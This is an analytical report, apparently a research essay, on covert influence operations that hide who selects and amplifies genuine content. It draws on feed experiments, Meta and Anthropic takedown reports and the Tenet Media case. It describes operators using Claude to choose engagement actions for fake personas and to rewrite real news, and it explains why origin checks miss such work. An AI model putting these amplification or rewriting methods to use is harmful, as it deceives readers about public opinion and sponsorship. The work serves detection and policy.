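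When curation is covert, the reader has none of this knowledge. She doesn't see anyone selecting the posts, and she can't infer anything from a missing post, because every feed leaves out nearly everything. She can only keep a general suspicion. If she starts with a 1% suspicion that someone is arranging her feed to show 18 posts against and 2 in favour, whatever the real division of opinion, then seeing that mix raises her suspicion to about 18%, because on her starting assumptions a random sample would produce it only 1 time in 21. Her estimate falls from 86% to 80%. If she had started at 10%, her suspicion would rise to 70% and her estimate would fall to 61%.

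Readers can also be too suspicious. If the feed was an honest sample from a public that really was 86% opposed, the trusting reader would judge public opinion correctly and the wary one would not. A reader cannot tell whether the sample is honest unless she learns who chose the posts, which is the theoretical argument for sponsor disclosure.

### Accurate news that misleads

Some of the best evidence comes from research on COVID-19 vaccines. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much 13,206 vaccine-related links changed Americans' intentions to get vaccinated. They based each link's impact on how persuasive it was and how many people saw it. They measured persuasion in experiments with 18,725 participants, then used crowd workers and machine learning to extend the results to the remaining links.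 The best predictor of a fall in intentions was how strongly a story implied that vaccines endanger health.

According to CIDRAP's news report on the study, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by about 0.05 percentage points. Unflagged links that encouraged scepticism lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Flagged links had a larger effect per view, but far fewer people saw them. More than 50 million users saw a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, over six times the views of all the flagged links combined. The headline was accurate, but readers learned of only one case, not how many vaccinated doctors had stayed well or how many healthy people had died in the same fortnight without a vaccine.

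An unflagged story isn't necessarily true, since fact-checkers look at only some stories. The study also measured intentions, and MIT Sloan (2024), where two of its authors worked, said that a widely repeated figure of about 3 million lost vaccinations came from an exploratory analysis. However, Allen and colleagues counted only posts with links, so they may have underestimated the total. The bigger limitation for this subject is that the *Tribune* story spread without anyone needing to hide anything. The paper published it under its own name, users shared it, and Facebook ranked it. The study shows how much accurate material can do once tens of millions of people see it, but not whether a covert operation could reach that many people.

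In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues studied who shares such stories. They collected the news links that a panel of 1.6 million US Twitter users, matched to voter records, posted between May 2018 and November 2021. They measured how often the same people shared each article from a reliable outlet alongside articles from fake-news sites, adjusting for the article's popularity. The study compared the top 1%, the "co-shared" group, with articles from the same outlets that fell outside the top 5%.

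Goel and colleagues next used software to reduce texts to short narratives such as "vaccine kill people". They collected narratives that recurred on fake-news sites or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and counted them in the mainstream articles. Co-shared articles contained 0.94 of these narratives on average, and comparison articles contained 0.58. Differences in what conservative readers share could explain part of the gap, but after the researchers controlled for the politics of each article's audience, co-shared articles still had 1.24 times the odds of containing such a narrative.

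One of their examples is a *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true, but this can happen even if the vaccine works well. Suppose 80% of people have had the vaccine and it halves their risk of dying. Vaccinated people outnumber unvaccinated people four to one, so at half the risk they will have twice as many deaths, or two thirds of the total. People who shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable sites shared this one disproportionately. The newspaper later changed the headline.

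The narrative counts are a crude measure, because a newspaper article that shares a phrase with a false story may be rebutting it. The list of narratives also includes "russian hack dnc", a claim that the Mueller report affirmed and some of the unreliable articles denied. University of Maryland publicity for the study said that some users deliberately repurpose credible journalism, but sharing records cannot establish intent. Matching the panel to voter records also leaves out most invented people, so the study covers real American voters and provides almost no evidence about fake accounts or foreign operators.

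### Experiments that reorder feeds

Neither vaccine study changed what people saw in their own feeds, but several field experiments have. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five rankings meant to improve relations between Democrats and Republicans.

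| Experiment | Setting | Users | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 10 days, summer 2024 | 1,256 | With fewer hostile posts, feelings towards the other party were 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale; with more, 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks, summer 2023 | 4,965 | Switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right; switching it off had no effect |
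| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, six months, 2024–25 | 9,386 | The gap in warmth between a user's own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on average |

The half of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment that added hostile posts comes closest to testing a curator with an agenda. A browser extension took real posts from other participants' feeds and inserted about 11 a day, while the average participant viewed 158 posts a day. The added posts cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 4.8. Participants also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment. Across the whole study, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. All of them had knowingly installed the extension, so they had more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary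 reader.

Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests that the effects of changing what people see can last after the change is reversed. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists and became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively. People who were already using the algorithm and switched it off kept following the same accounts and did not change their views. Party loyalty did not change in either group. If this lasting effect holds more widely, an operation that persuades people to follow a Page would not have to keep boosting its posts. But the users who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

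The largest of the three experiments found the smallest effects. Three of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had specified in advance changed: hostility between parties, time spent on the platforms, and the quality of users' experiences, which got slightly worse. One ranker filled up to 15% of users' feeds with posts from 95 credible news outlets, but those users knew no more about the news afterwards. Participants' estimates of support for partisan violence, the outcome closest to the 100-post example, did not change. This is a weak test of the example because no ranker picked posts for what they said about violence.

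Some experiments found little or no effect on polarization. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports three experiments with slanted YouTube recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), researchers substantially reduced what users saw from politically like-minded sources, and polarization stayed the same. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, that removing an influence does not undo it, might account for the Facebook result but not the YouTube one.

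In all these experiments, researchers or a platform controlled the ranking. A covert operation with a few dozen accounts cannot insert 11 posts a day into a chosen person's feed, so it has to get its posts ranked highly by the algorithm or buy ads. The researchers also did not check where the posts came from, so some may have been fake or machine-written. None of the three main experiments tested whether people misjudge public opinion after reading a one-sided set of genuine posts, so the 86% in the example remains a calculation about an ideal reader.

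### Editing, advocacy and the hidden selector

An editor who picks ten stories out of several hundred also gives readers an unrepresentative sample, and so does a charity that publicises only the studies that support its cause. If selection misleads, all journalism and advocacy would seem to mislead, and "covert curation" might just be a name for advocacy one dislikes.

Selection can mislead without any bad intent. Weatherall and colleagues replaced their propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each treatment every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the average result in favour of B was stronger. But they got there much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and "fair" reporting did not do better than reporting two results at random in any setting. Weatherall and colleagues point out that university teachers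 and writers of literature reviews also have to select, and that their own beliefs guide what they choose.

Both a covert operation and a newspaper can mislead, so the difference between them is in what readers can find out about who selected the content. Someone who picks up a charity's leaflet knows that the charity chose the studies and can guess why. She can discount them, as Milgrom's buyer would, or look up what the charity's critics say. If the charity instead circulates the same studies through 30 invented citizens, she has no reason to do either. The second case is wrong because the charity hides who chose the studies, even though they are just as real as those in the leaflet.

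Disclosing who is behind a campaign may not be enough to keep it from misleading people. The tobacco companies' committee had "Tobacco Industry" in its name, and Oreskes and Conway argue that its campaign worked anyway, perhaps partly because it presented itself as a sponsor of research without revealing its purpose. Readers may also fail to discount information they know comes from an interested party.

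Other cases are harder to classify. Users of X know that a company ranks the posts they see, but few know that in 2023 the ranking favoured conservative content. An exiled opposition group that anonymously circulates genuine footage of police violence fits the definition of a covert influence operation. Like a disguised government account, it keeps its audience from knowing who selected the material, although it may have a much better reason to hide.

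## How do operations choose and amplify content they did not write?

The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation could see every study and only had to pass on the convenient ones. People who run covert operations on social media have to find convenient posts among millions, and they need accounts that look independent to boost those posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used the company's AI model, Claude, to automate much of this work.

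The service ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries outside the United States. Each account had an invented persona with its own political leaning. The operator used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post, depending on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the comments, in a suitable language, and prompts for image generators. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that a state was involved.

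The result of an origin check, such as running a watermark detector or looking for an article on the publisher's own site, depends here on which action the persona took. A comment was new, machine-written text, but a check would probably not have settled its origin, because Claude's text had no watermark at the time and a reply of a sentence or two is too short for an AI-text detector to judge reliably. A shared post still consisted of the original author's words, so a detector that classed it as human-written would have been right. A like adds no text, and ignoring a post leaves no trace outside the operator's own systems. Provenance tools mark what an AI model produces for publication, but the novel part of this operation was the unpublished choice among these four actions.

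Anthropic could see the operator's decisions because the operator had to send material to Claude to get them. X and Facebook could see the activity that followed. Readers of the liked posts saw real posts with slightly higher like counts. If the operator had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would have had a record of the decisions.

Anthropic reported that the fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, probably hundreds for each fake one. That figure measures the fake accounts' activity, not how many real users replied or changed their minds. None of the content went viral, which Anthropic attributes to the operator promoting moderate views and aiming for steady, long-term engagement. The figures would look much the same if the operator had wanted attention and failed to get it.

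### Genuine news as message and as cover

ANO Dialog, the Moscow organisation that promoted the Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, also ran a network aimed at Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026. It supported the Strong Armenia party and the billionaire Samvel Karapetyan, and it addressed Armenians at home and in Germany, France and the United States. The operators repeatedly boosted genuine news articles that suited them and sent users to real media sites. According to Meta, they did this to make their accounts more credible. One account belonged to "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old living between Berlin and Yerevan who offered honest opinions about Armenia. Meta thinks AI probably generated her. The operators also made AI videos that matched their profile photos, and they ran their own news brand, "Ar Media".

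An origin check would have found nothing wrong with any of the genuine articles. It might have flagged Ani's photo or videos if the tool that made them added a watermark. A careful reader who checked only the articles would have had slightly more reason to trust Ani.

In the Dmitriev campaign, the genuine articles seem to have been part of the message, like the planted pieces, which the operators promoted with ads. An origin check on a planted piece would correctly show that a site such as "Wall Street Publication" had published it, but a reader would also need to know that the site sells space. The Reuters and Politico articles have no similar fact about the publisher to discover.

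If the operators ran their survey about Dmitriev both before and after the promotion, they may have a better estimate of its effect than anyone outside Russia, although Meta does not report any results. But the surveys may have been propaganda as much as measurement. Elsewhere in the campaign, the surveys often used leading, emotional questions, and ads then presented the answers as trustworthy statistics. In Moldova the operators hid behind an invented research institute that GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, first exposed. An origin check does poorly on such surveys because the slant is in the questions, and real people may have given every answer.

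The US Justice Department had already linked ANO Dialog to Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian influence operation that Meta tracks, which relies on a constantly changing supply of spoofed websites. Readers can catch a spoofed site by looking closely at its web address, but they would find nothing wrong with a link to the real Reuters. Meta found that the actors behind Doppelganger kept using spoofed sites while they launched these newer campaigns, so they have added genuine news to their methods without giving up forgery.

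The table gives Meta's figures for both ANO Dialog networks and for two earlier networks, from Moldova and Belarus, that also used real material.

| Network | Real material it used | What Meta removed | Followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANO Dialog, aimed at Armenia and its diaspora | News articles | 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 13 Instagram accounts | 9,600 (Pages), 10,400 (Instagram) | Not stated |
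| ANO Dialog, aimed at Moldova, the US, Ukraine and several African countries | News articles, including those on Dmitriev | 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, 3 Groups, 14 Instagram accounts | 8,000 (Pages), 900 (Instagram) | Not stated |
| Moldova, domestic | Interviews with residents | 15 Facebook accounts, 6 Pages, 7 Groups, 4 Instagram accounts | 6,300 (Pages), 27,400 (Groups), 119,400 (Instagram) | About $300 |
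| Belarus, aimed at Poland | Material from a hack | 4 Facebook accounts, 12 Pages, 21 Instagram accounts | 200 (Pages), 3,300 (Instagram) | About $1,800 |

The Dmitriev campaign was only one part of its network, so the American share of those 8,000 followers is unknown. If nobody followed more than one of the 58 Pages, they averaged about 140 followers each.

### Interviews with real residents

Gagauzia is an autonomous region in southern Moldova. Meta linked the Moldovan network to people associated with the region's government, the Gagauz Executive Committee, and reported that they may have used state resources to run it. The network's operators supported the Heart of Moldova party. They filmed interviews with local residents and published them as "Voice of Gagauzia", so that the series looked like an independent local project.

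The operators shot the footage, but the words were the residents' own, and as far as Meta reports, the residents were real. If the camera had signed its recordings, a content credential could have authenticated the footage and listed any cuts an editor made. It would not have listed the people the crew interviewed but left out, or those it decided not to approach. Meta does not say how the operators chose whom to film or which answers to use, so they may not have selected at all, and the residents' views may have been typical of the region.

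Even then, the series would have deceived its audience about who was behind it. Under a neutral name, the interviews looked more like a sample of local opinion than they would have on Heart of Moldova's own Page.

This network had by far the largest following of the four, mostly on four Instagram accounts. Of the two networks whose ad spending is known, it spent less. Meta does not say which accounts carried the interviews, so the 119,400 Instagram followers do not measure the audience of "Voice of Gagauzia".

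### Hacked material

In a hack-and-leak operation, someone steals private material and publishes it to damage its owner. The network from Belarus, which also had links to Russia, amplified material from one such campaign against a Polish member of the European Parliament. Meta does not accuse the network of carrying out the hack or say whether the material was genuine, which matters for an origin check.

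Suppose the material was genuine and included emails. Mail servers often add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, and anyone with the email and the server's public key can confirm that the signed parts are unchanged. A successful check would help the people spreading the leak, because the politician could no longer dismiss the email as a forgery. It would not show who stole the mailbox, which messages the thief held back, or that the Polish-looking account sharing the email belonged to a foreign network.

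Provenance can also help with leaks. A thief who slips one forged message in among a hundred real ones relies on readers to judge the whole batch together. Checking each message separately could expose the forgery, or at least show that it lacks a signature the others have.

The same network ran ads from fake accounts that claimed to represent Poland's governing Civic Coalition. The ads framed Coalition policies to look controversial to opposition supporters. If Polish parties routinely signed their ads and platforms showed voters which ads were signed, the missing signature would have been a warning. The network therefore used both material that might pass an origin check and material that should fail one.

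### Paid views and copied clips

An operation can also boost a politician's own account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform aimed at Malaysian voters, which Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology firm in Istanbul. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and put new ones through a "warm-up" period to make them look real before use. Users could set the number of artificial views for each target on a dashboard, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the account of the sitting prime minister. Anthropic describes the request as supporting him and does not report that he or his office knew of it.

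An origin check on the prime minister's posts would show that they came from the prime minister's account. The false part was the number of views, which X displays beside the post and which is not in any file that a provenance tool could examine. (The platform had plenty of false content too, including fabricated dossiers on an opposition politician.)

*Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) examines the business of political influencers in the United States before the 2026 midterm elections. It cites reporting by *The New York Times* that bot accounts based in India were posting street interviews with Michigan voters for a fee. If the interviews are genuine, a check of the video would find nothing fake, as with "Voice of Gagauzia". The operators in Gagauzia disguised who produced the interviews, whereas in the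 Michigan case someone rented accounts to circulate them, and a viewer who saw the same interview several times could easily have supposed that local people were sharing it.

A case from California's 2026 race for governor is harder to classify. Semafor's *California influencer disclosures offer a glimpse* reported that a dozen Instagram accounts with millions of followers shared the same clip or meme attacking candidate Xavier Becerra at the same time, with slightly different branding. Other accounts around the world had recirculated a post supporting his rival Tom Steyer. After complaints, the state's campaign finance regulator investigated whether Steyer's campaign had broken transparency rules. The campaign denied it, and according to Linzer and colleagues the regulator closed the case without fines.

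Nobody has shown that the accounts that reposted the pro-Steyer material were working for anyone. Semafor noted that they may just have been chasing engagement, since their other posts ranged from football memes to unchecked health claims. A content credential would not help settle this, because a credential on an original clip would not validate on rebranded copies. A fingerprint could show that the dozen accounts that attacked Becerra had posted versions of one clip, but twelve meme accounts copying a popular joke from one another would produce the same match. The simultaneous posting is better evidence that someone organised the attack, though it does not identify a sponsor.

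### Linking or rewriting

Operators can rewrite a real article instead of linking to it, which lets them change any paragraph that does not suit the client. Anthropic found that LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, had used Claude to do this. The agency's software took real stories by legitimate journalists and produced slanted versions for different countries and political audiences, sometimes turning the same story in opposite directions. It also added political angles to stories that had none. The agency used about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The Malaysian platform had a smaller version of the same system, which rewrote Malaysian reporting for a fake outlet called "Malaysia Pulse".

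An operation that rewrites genuine material loses much of the protection that the material offers. The new article is machine-written and long enough to give an AI-text detector a fair chance of flagging it, its named author does not exist, and anyone who finds the original can compare the two. The sites also exposed their coordination in September 2025 by publishing nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

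If origin checks become more common, they will probably make rewriting content riskier and leave linking to it as safe as it is now. That would push operators towards material they cannot fully control. A Reuters article about Dmitriev is less useful to a Russian sponsor than one the sponsor wrote, and a suitable article may not exist. The ANO Dialog operators apparently ran into this limit, since they used planted articles as well as real ones.

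### Fake accounts and missing effects

The networks that Meta and Anthropic removed combined genuine material with fake or disguised accounts. The influence service that Anthropic removed and the Malaysian platform used fake accounts to make real posts look more popular. The Armenian network used real articles to make fake accounts look more trustworthy. The networks are similar partly because Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) requires false identities. The California accounts may show what amplification looks like without false identities. A regulator, a rival campaign and several journalists took an interest in that race, but it is still unclear whether anyone paid for the reposts.

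The reports contain very little about the operations' effects. Anthropic often sees an operation while the operators are still building it but loses sight of it once it goes live, and then depends on open-source research, public reporting and data from other companies. Across the nine cases in its 2026 report, most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement. The Malaysian dashboard showed millions of likes and views for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures. They came from the operator's own software, and the operator sells artificial views, so it has a reason to report high numbers.

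Anthropic rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Category One covers content that stays in one community on one platform. Higher categories reflect spread to more platforms, coverage in mainstream media, and finally a policy response or a call to violence. Anthropic rated the Malaysian platform Category Two because it spread material on several platforms with no sign of reaching real communities.

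*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that seek virality but misses those that do not need it. Using the influence service from 2025 as an example, the paper proposes a framework that also considers how well an operation has settled into a community. The criticism is fair, but the paper gives no evidence that the service's accounts settled into any community. A hundred personas that liked thousands of posts may have had no effect.

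The scale is also hard to apply to genuine material. A Reuters article is mainstream media coverage before any operation promotes it, and a prime minister's posts already have a large audience, so a high number of readers doesn't show what the operation achieved. That depends on how many people saw the article only because the network promoted it, and whether reading it changed their view of Dmitriev.

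Platforms could answer the first part. Meta could count the people who saw the Reuters and Politico articles through the accounts and ads it removed, and compare that number with the total who saw the articles on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's entry on the network gives the number of followers, but not views of the articles or spending on the ads that promoted the campaign.

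## How do operations work through paid people and real news outlets?

ANO Dialog promoted genuine articles about Kirill Dmitriev through disguised accounts, which Meta found and removed. A sponsor can avoid much of that risk by paying real people to speak for it or by placing its material in a real newspaper.

In December 2025, Meta described what a sponsor gains by hiring local freelancers. Operators are most exposed to detection while they acquire and disguise accounts. Freelancers already have mature accounts under their real names, so hiring them lets operators skip that stage. Freelancers also know the local audience, and because they do the posting, the sponsor leaves few traces of its own.

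An influencer can also offer an audience. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts from covert operations got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably one of the main reasons.

### Freelancers in sub-Saharan Africa

The larger of the two African campaigns that Meta reported in December 2025 used 67 Facebook accounts, 70 Pages and 2 Groups. About 621,400 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, compared with fewer than 10,000 for either of the ANO Dialog networks. The campaign spent around $107,300 on ads, mostly in US dollars, South African rand and Nigerian naira. Its freelancers worked mainly in Mali, Burkina Faso, Gabon, Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal, Angola and Benin. They described themselves as social media managers or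 search-engine specialists, and some had profiles on freelance sites such as Upwork.

Meta thinks the freelancers worked separately and probably took instructions from a central source outside its platforms. It also thinks most of them did not know about the Russian backing, because it has no evidence that they did. But any conversation in which a client explained who he was would have taken place where Meta could not see it.

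Meta removed the freelancers for disguising words in ads and returning through fake accounts, whether or not they knew who was paying. Even a freelancer who didn't know Russia was involved must have known that this broke the rules.

Sponsors quickly replaced the social media managers Meta removed, so the campaigns continued with little interruption. The freelancers had more to lose than the sponsors, because a ban could also cut them off from legitimate work. Meta said it wanted the report to help freelancers think critically about who they were working for. Meta also expects sponsors to use more paid intermediaries as platforms get better at detecting fake accounts.

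### What the intermediary knows

The second African campaign was smaller, with 10 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 9 Instagram accounts. About 20,800 accounts followed the Pages and 3,100 the Instagram accounts. For most of the campaign, one person in Cameroon ran its Facebook and Instagram accounts, probably on behalf of employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The campaign presented "Allô Afrique" and "Derniere Minute", which were also on Telegram, TikTok and X, as independent grassroots news outlets.

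Meta thinks this operator may have known who the sponsor was. The outlets sometimes shared RT-branded material, and some of their videos featured RT employees without disclosing their employer, so someone handling this material every week had a fair chance of guessing who was behind it. The operator also had a Page advertising a digital communications agency, so the job may have looked like ordinary client work.

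An intermediary who doesn't know who the sponsor is cannot expose it and can sincerely deny the connection. But the sponsor then has to give instructions through a cover story, which the intermediary may question. An intermediary who knows the sponsor's identity can take direct orders, but can also pass those orders to a journalist or a prosecutor.

A sponsor can also hire real people to run fake accounts. In August 2026 Meta reported a network in France and Spain aimed at audiences in France and seven African countries. It removed 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts. About 184,200 accounts followed the Pages, and the network had spent around $21,400 on ads. Meta traced it to foreign freelancers, probably working for people in Russia who wanted to hide the network's origin. The freelancers ran the Pages through fake profiles, some of which seem to have come from account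 farms, which create accounts in bulk for sale. (In a separate fraud investigation, Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan. It thinks someone was ageing them for later use.)

The sponsor in this case paid the freelancers for their labour and to distance itself from the work, but not for their reputations. The network built its audience with patriotic ads that avoided politics and so fell outside Meta's rules on political advertising. It then reached its followers with political messages in ordinary posts, which were free and had no ad label.

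### Tenet Media

The fullest public record of a foreign sponsor hiring influencers comes from a criminal case, *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice charged the two RT employees with conspiring to launder money and to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). That law requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government, to register. Prosecutors allege that RT secretly put nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that published political videos. The indictment does not name the company, but Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026) identifies it as Tenet Media, founded by Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, a Canadian couple.

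RT lost its distribution in the West after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and its editor-in-chief later boasted of having built "an entire empire of covert projects". The founders had worked for RT before the invasion. One billed RT's parent organisation for about 217 videos, of which about 209 appeared on the founder's personal YouTube channels without any mention of RT. During that period, a producer told the other founder that many people agreed to be interviewed until they heard the name RT, so the producer had stopped giving it. The message is direct evidence that hiding a sponsor changes how people respond, though it concerns guests rather than viewers.

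#### An invented investor

Two of the commentators the founders recruited had about 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers. Prosecutors say the founders and the RT employees worked together to deceive both commentators about the source of the money, which supposedly came from a private investor called Eduard Grigoriann. Neither Grigoriann nor his three representatives existed, and the U.S. Department of Justice says one person played all four.

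The first commentator pressed for evidence that Grigoriann was real. After more than two months he received a one-page profile of a banker who had worked in Brussels and France. He objected to a reference to "social justice", which seemed odd for someone funding a conservative network, but he eventually signed. The people behind the personas made mistakes. One representative repeatedly misspelled his employer's surname. "Grigoriann", supposedly in Paris, arrived an hour early for a call scheduled for 5 p.m. Paris time. It was 4:58 p.m. in Moscow, and two minutes later he searched Google for the time in Paris. The commentator's assistant would have seen only a scheduling mistake.

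According to the indictment, the founders knew more. While recruiting commentators for Grigoriann, they referred in private messages to "the Russians", the term they had used for RT when they worked for it openly. Once, while waiting for a late payment, one founder looked up the time in Moscow. The government has not charged either founder. Some former prosecutors speculated to Columbia Journalism Review that there was too little evidence against the couple, or even that the couple were also unaware. The journalist thought this unlikely because of the messages.

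#### Weak control over expensive people

The commentators made their own videos, so RT needed another way to publish material it had chosen. Kalashnikov joined Tenet as an outside editor. Afanasyeva joined as "Helena Shudra", supposedly a member of his team, and later added a second persona, "Victoria Pesti". Between January and June 2024 she supplied about 841 clips, which Tenet's staff routinely posted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* puts Tenet's total output at nearly 2,000 videos, so her clips may have made up about two fifths of it.

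Staff sometimes objected. When Afanasyeva sent a video of an American commentator admiring a Russian grocery store, a producer complained that it felt like "overt shilling", but posted it after a founder approved. After gunmen killed about 145 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Afanasyeva asked for coverage that blamed Ukraine and the United States, although ISIS had claimed responsibility. A founder reported that one of the commentators was happy to provide it.

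The clip of that attack led to the only argument about provenance in the part of the record that covers Tenet's daily work. Someone had blurred the footage's visible watermark (a logo stamped on the picture), and a producer and a founder both disliked the blurring. The producers found a copy without the logo and posted that instead. They had worried about where the footage came from, but the person who had asked for it was an RT employee using a false name.

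RT had less control over the commentators, partly because it was hard to make demands while hiding its identity. In February 2024 Afanasyeva complained that they rarely shared Tenet's videos with their own followers. A founder pointed out that their contracts didn't require it. Afanasyeva then repeated the request as Victoria Pesti, "from our investor's team", apparently to make it seem to come from a second person.

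As with the paid video-maker discussed earlier, valid credentials on the commentators' videos would have revealed nothing about the money. The opinions were apparently genuine. Chen has since said that Tenet's content was "solely the product of our creators' sincerely held beliefs", and Columbia Journalism Review notes that the influencers were paid to produce what they were already making.

It is therefore hard to say how much the money changed the commentators' own videos. RT may have paid mainly for more of the same commentary, on subjects such as immigration and inflation that already divided Americans, and for well-known names to appear alongside its clips. Chen's defence does not cover the clips because, according to the indictment, an RT employee chose them.

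#### Where the case stands

The case has not moved forward in public, and no court has tested the allegations. St. Denis (2026), in *The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back*, reported in May that the Justice Department had never released an update on the prosecution and that the two defendants were probably still in Russia. In June, Columbia Journalism Review described the case as open "but in paralysis".

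YouTube closed Tenet's channel and four others associated with Chen, and she and Donovan had to leave the United States. They returned in December 2025 with help from a senior adviser at the State Department, and Chen now has a new show. She denies the allegations. All the commentators have said they did not know about the Russian money. St. Denis found the best known of them doing better than before, and Jared Holt, who hosts a podcast about right-wing media, told her that the affair did not seem to have set anyone back except perhaps Chen. If so, influencers who accept money from a vaguely described investor risk little damage to their reputations.

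### Israel's influencers

The Israeli government has also paid for posts by American influencers, and part of the arrangement is public. JTA's *Inside Israel's 'Esther Project'* (2025) reported on Justice Department filings that described two parallel efforts, a large political advertising campaign and a network of influencers posting in a grassroots style. Under the influencer contract, which the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen reviewed, a small Washington firm called Bridges Partners ran the network for Israel's foreign ministry as a subcontractor of Havas Media Group Germany, an advertising company. The campaign was due to run from June to November 2025.

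Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, reported that the campaign involved 14 to 18 influencers. They had been due to begin posting in July, but their names were not public. Only a co-owner of the firm had registered as a foreign agent on the contract. Public Citizen argued that the law required the influencers to register too.

Anyone who looked up the filings could learn that Israel was paying for posts, but people who saw a post would know this only if the influencer had said so. Without the influencers' names, nobody outside the campaign could check whether they were labelling their posts or what they had been told about the client. The campaign was therefore covert for at least some of its audience, although the contractor had disclosed it to the government.

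Disclosing a sponsor but not its speakers can also hurt people who have taken no money. According to The American Conservative, the September filings set off widespread speculation about which pro-Israel influencers were being paid. Anyone who had posted in support of Israel out of conviction could be suspected of taking money. A later filing showed payments to consultants, some of them from a network of evangelical Christians close to Donald Trump.

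### What intermediaries cost

Documented payments vary enormously. The table compares the Israeli and Tenet figures with the pay that the BBC's undercover reporter found in Moldova.

| Person paid | Source of the money | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit posting on social media in Moldova | Russian-funded network | About $170 a month |
| Influencer in the Esther Project | Israel's foreign ministry | $6,143 to $7,372 a post (estimate) |
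| Tenet founder | RT, through shell companies (alleged) | $8,000 a month, rising to $25,000, plus commissions |
| First Tenet commentator | RT, through Tenet (alleged) | $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus bonuses |
| Second Tenet commentator | RT, through Tenet (alleged) | $100,000 a video |

Responsible Statecraft calculated the Israeli prices from an expected 75 to 90 posts. They imply a budget of about $553,000, or $31,000 to $39,000 per influencer. The first Tenet commentator's fee works out to about $23,000 a video. The second commentator's fee for one video would have covered a month's pay for nearly 600 of the Moldovan network's recruits.

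The recruits were ordinary people who provided labour and the appearance of local support, while the commentators each brought more than a million subscribers. RT may have overpaid for that audience. At full rate, the two commentators' contracts would have cost about $10 million a year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, RT wired about $9.7 million to Tenet between October 2023 and August 2024, so the two commentators probably received most of it. The first commentator made only about 130 of Tenet's videos, and the second was due to make one a week.

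Tenet's videos had drawn more than 16 million YouTube views, an average of about 8,000 each. RT paid about 61 cents per YouTube view, and less per view overall because Tenet also posted on TikTok, Instagram, X and other platforms. St. Denis reports that Lauren Southern, another of the commentators, played down the videos' reach in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee. Southern had an obvious interest in doing so, but the YouTube average supports her account.

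The freelance networks appear to have built their followings much more cheaply. The larger African campaign spent about 17 cents on ads per Page follower, and the one in France and Spain spent about 12 cents. These figures leave out the freelancers' pay, which Meta doesn't report, and some of the followers may be fake. A follower is also not the same as a view, but someone who follows a Page may see its posts for months, and the sponsor doesn't have to pay a famous person for each post.

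The fees an investor agrees to pay can be evidence of its motives. In February 2023 one of Tenet's founders warned that the channel would struggle to recover the two commentators' fees from advertising and sponsors. Six days later the investor's representative wrote that they would "love to move forward". A commercial investor would normally have asked for lower fees or walked away, but a state seeking influence can accept the loss as a campaign cost.

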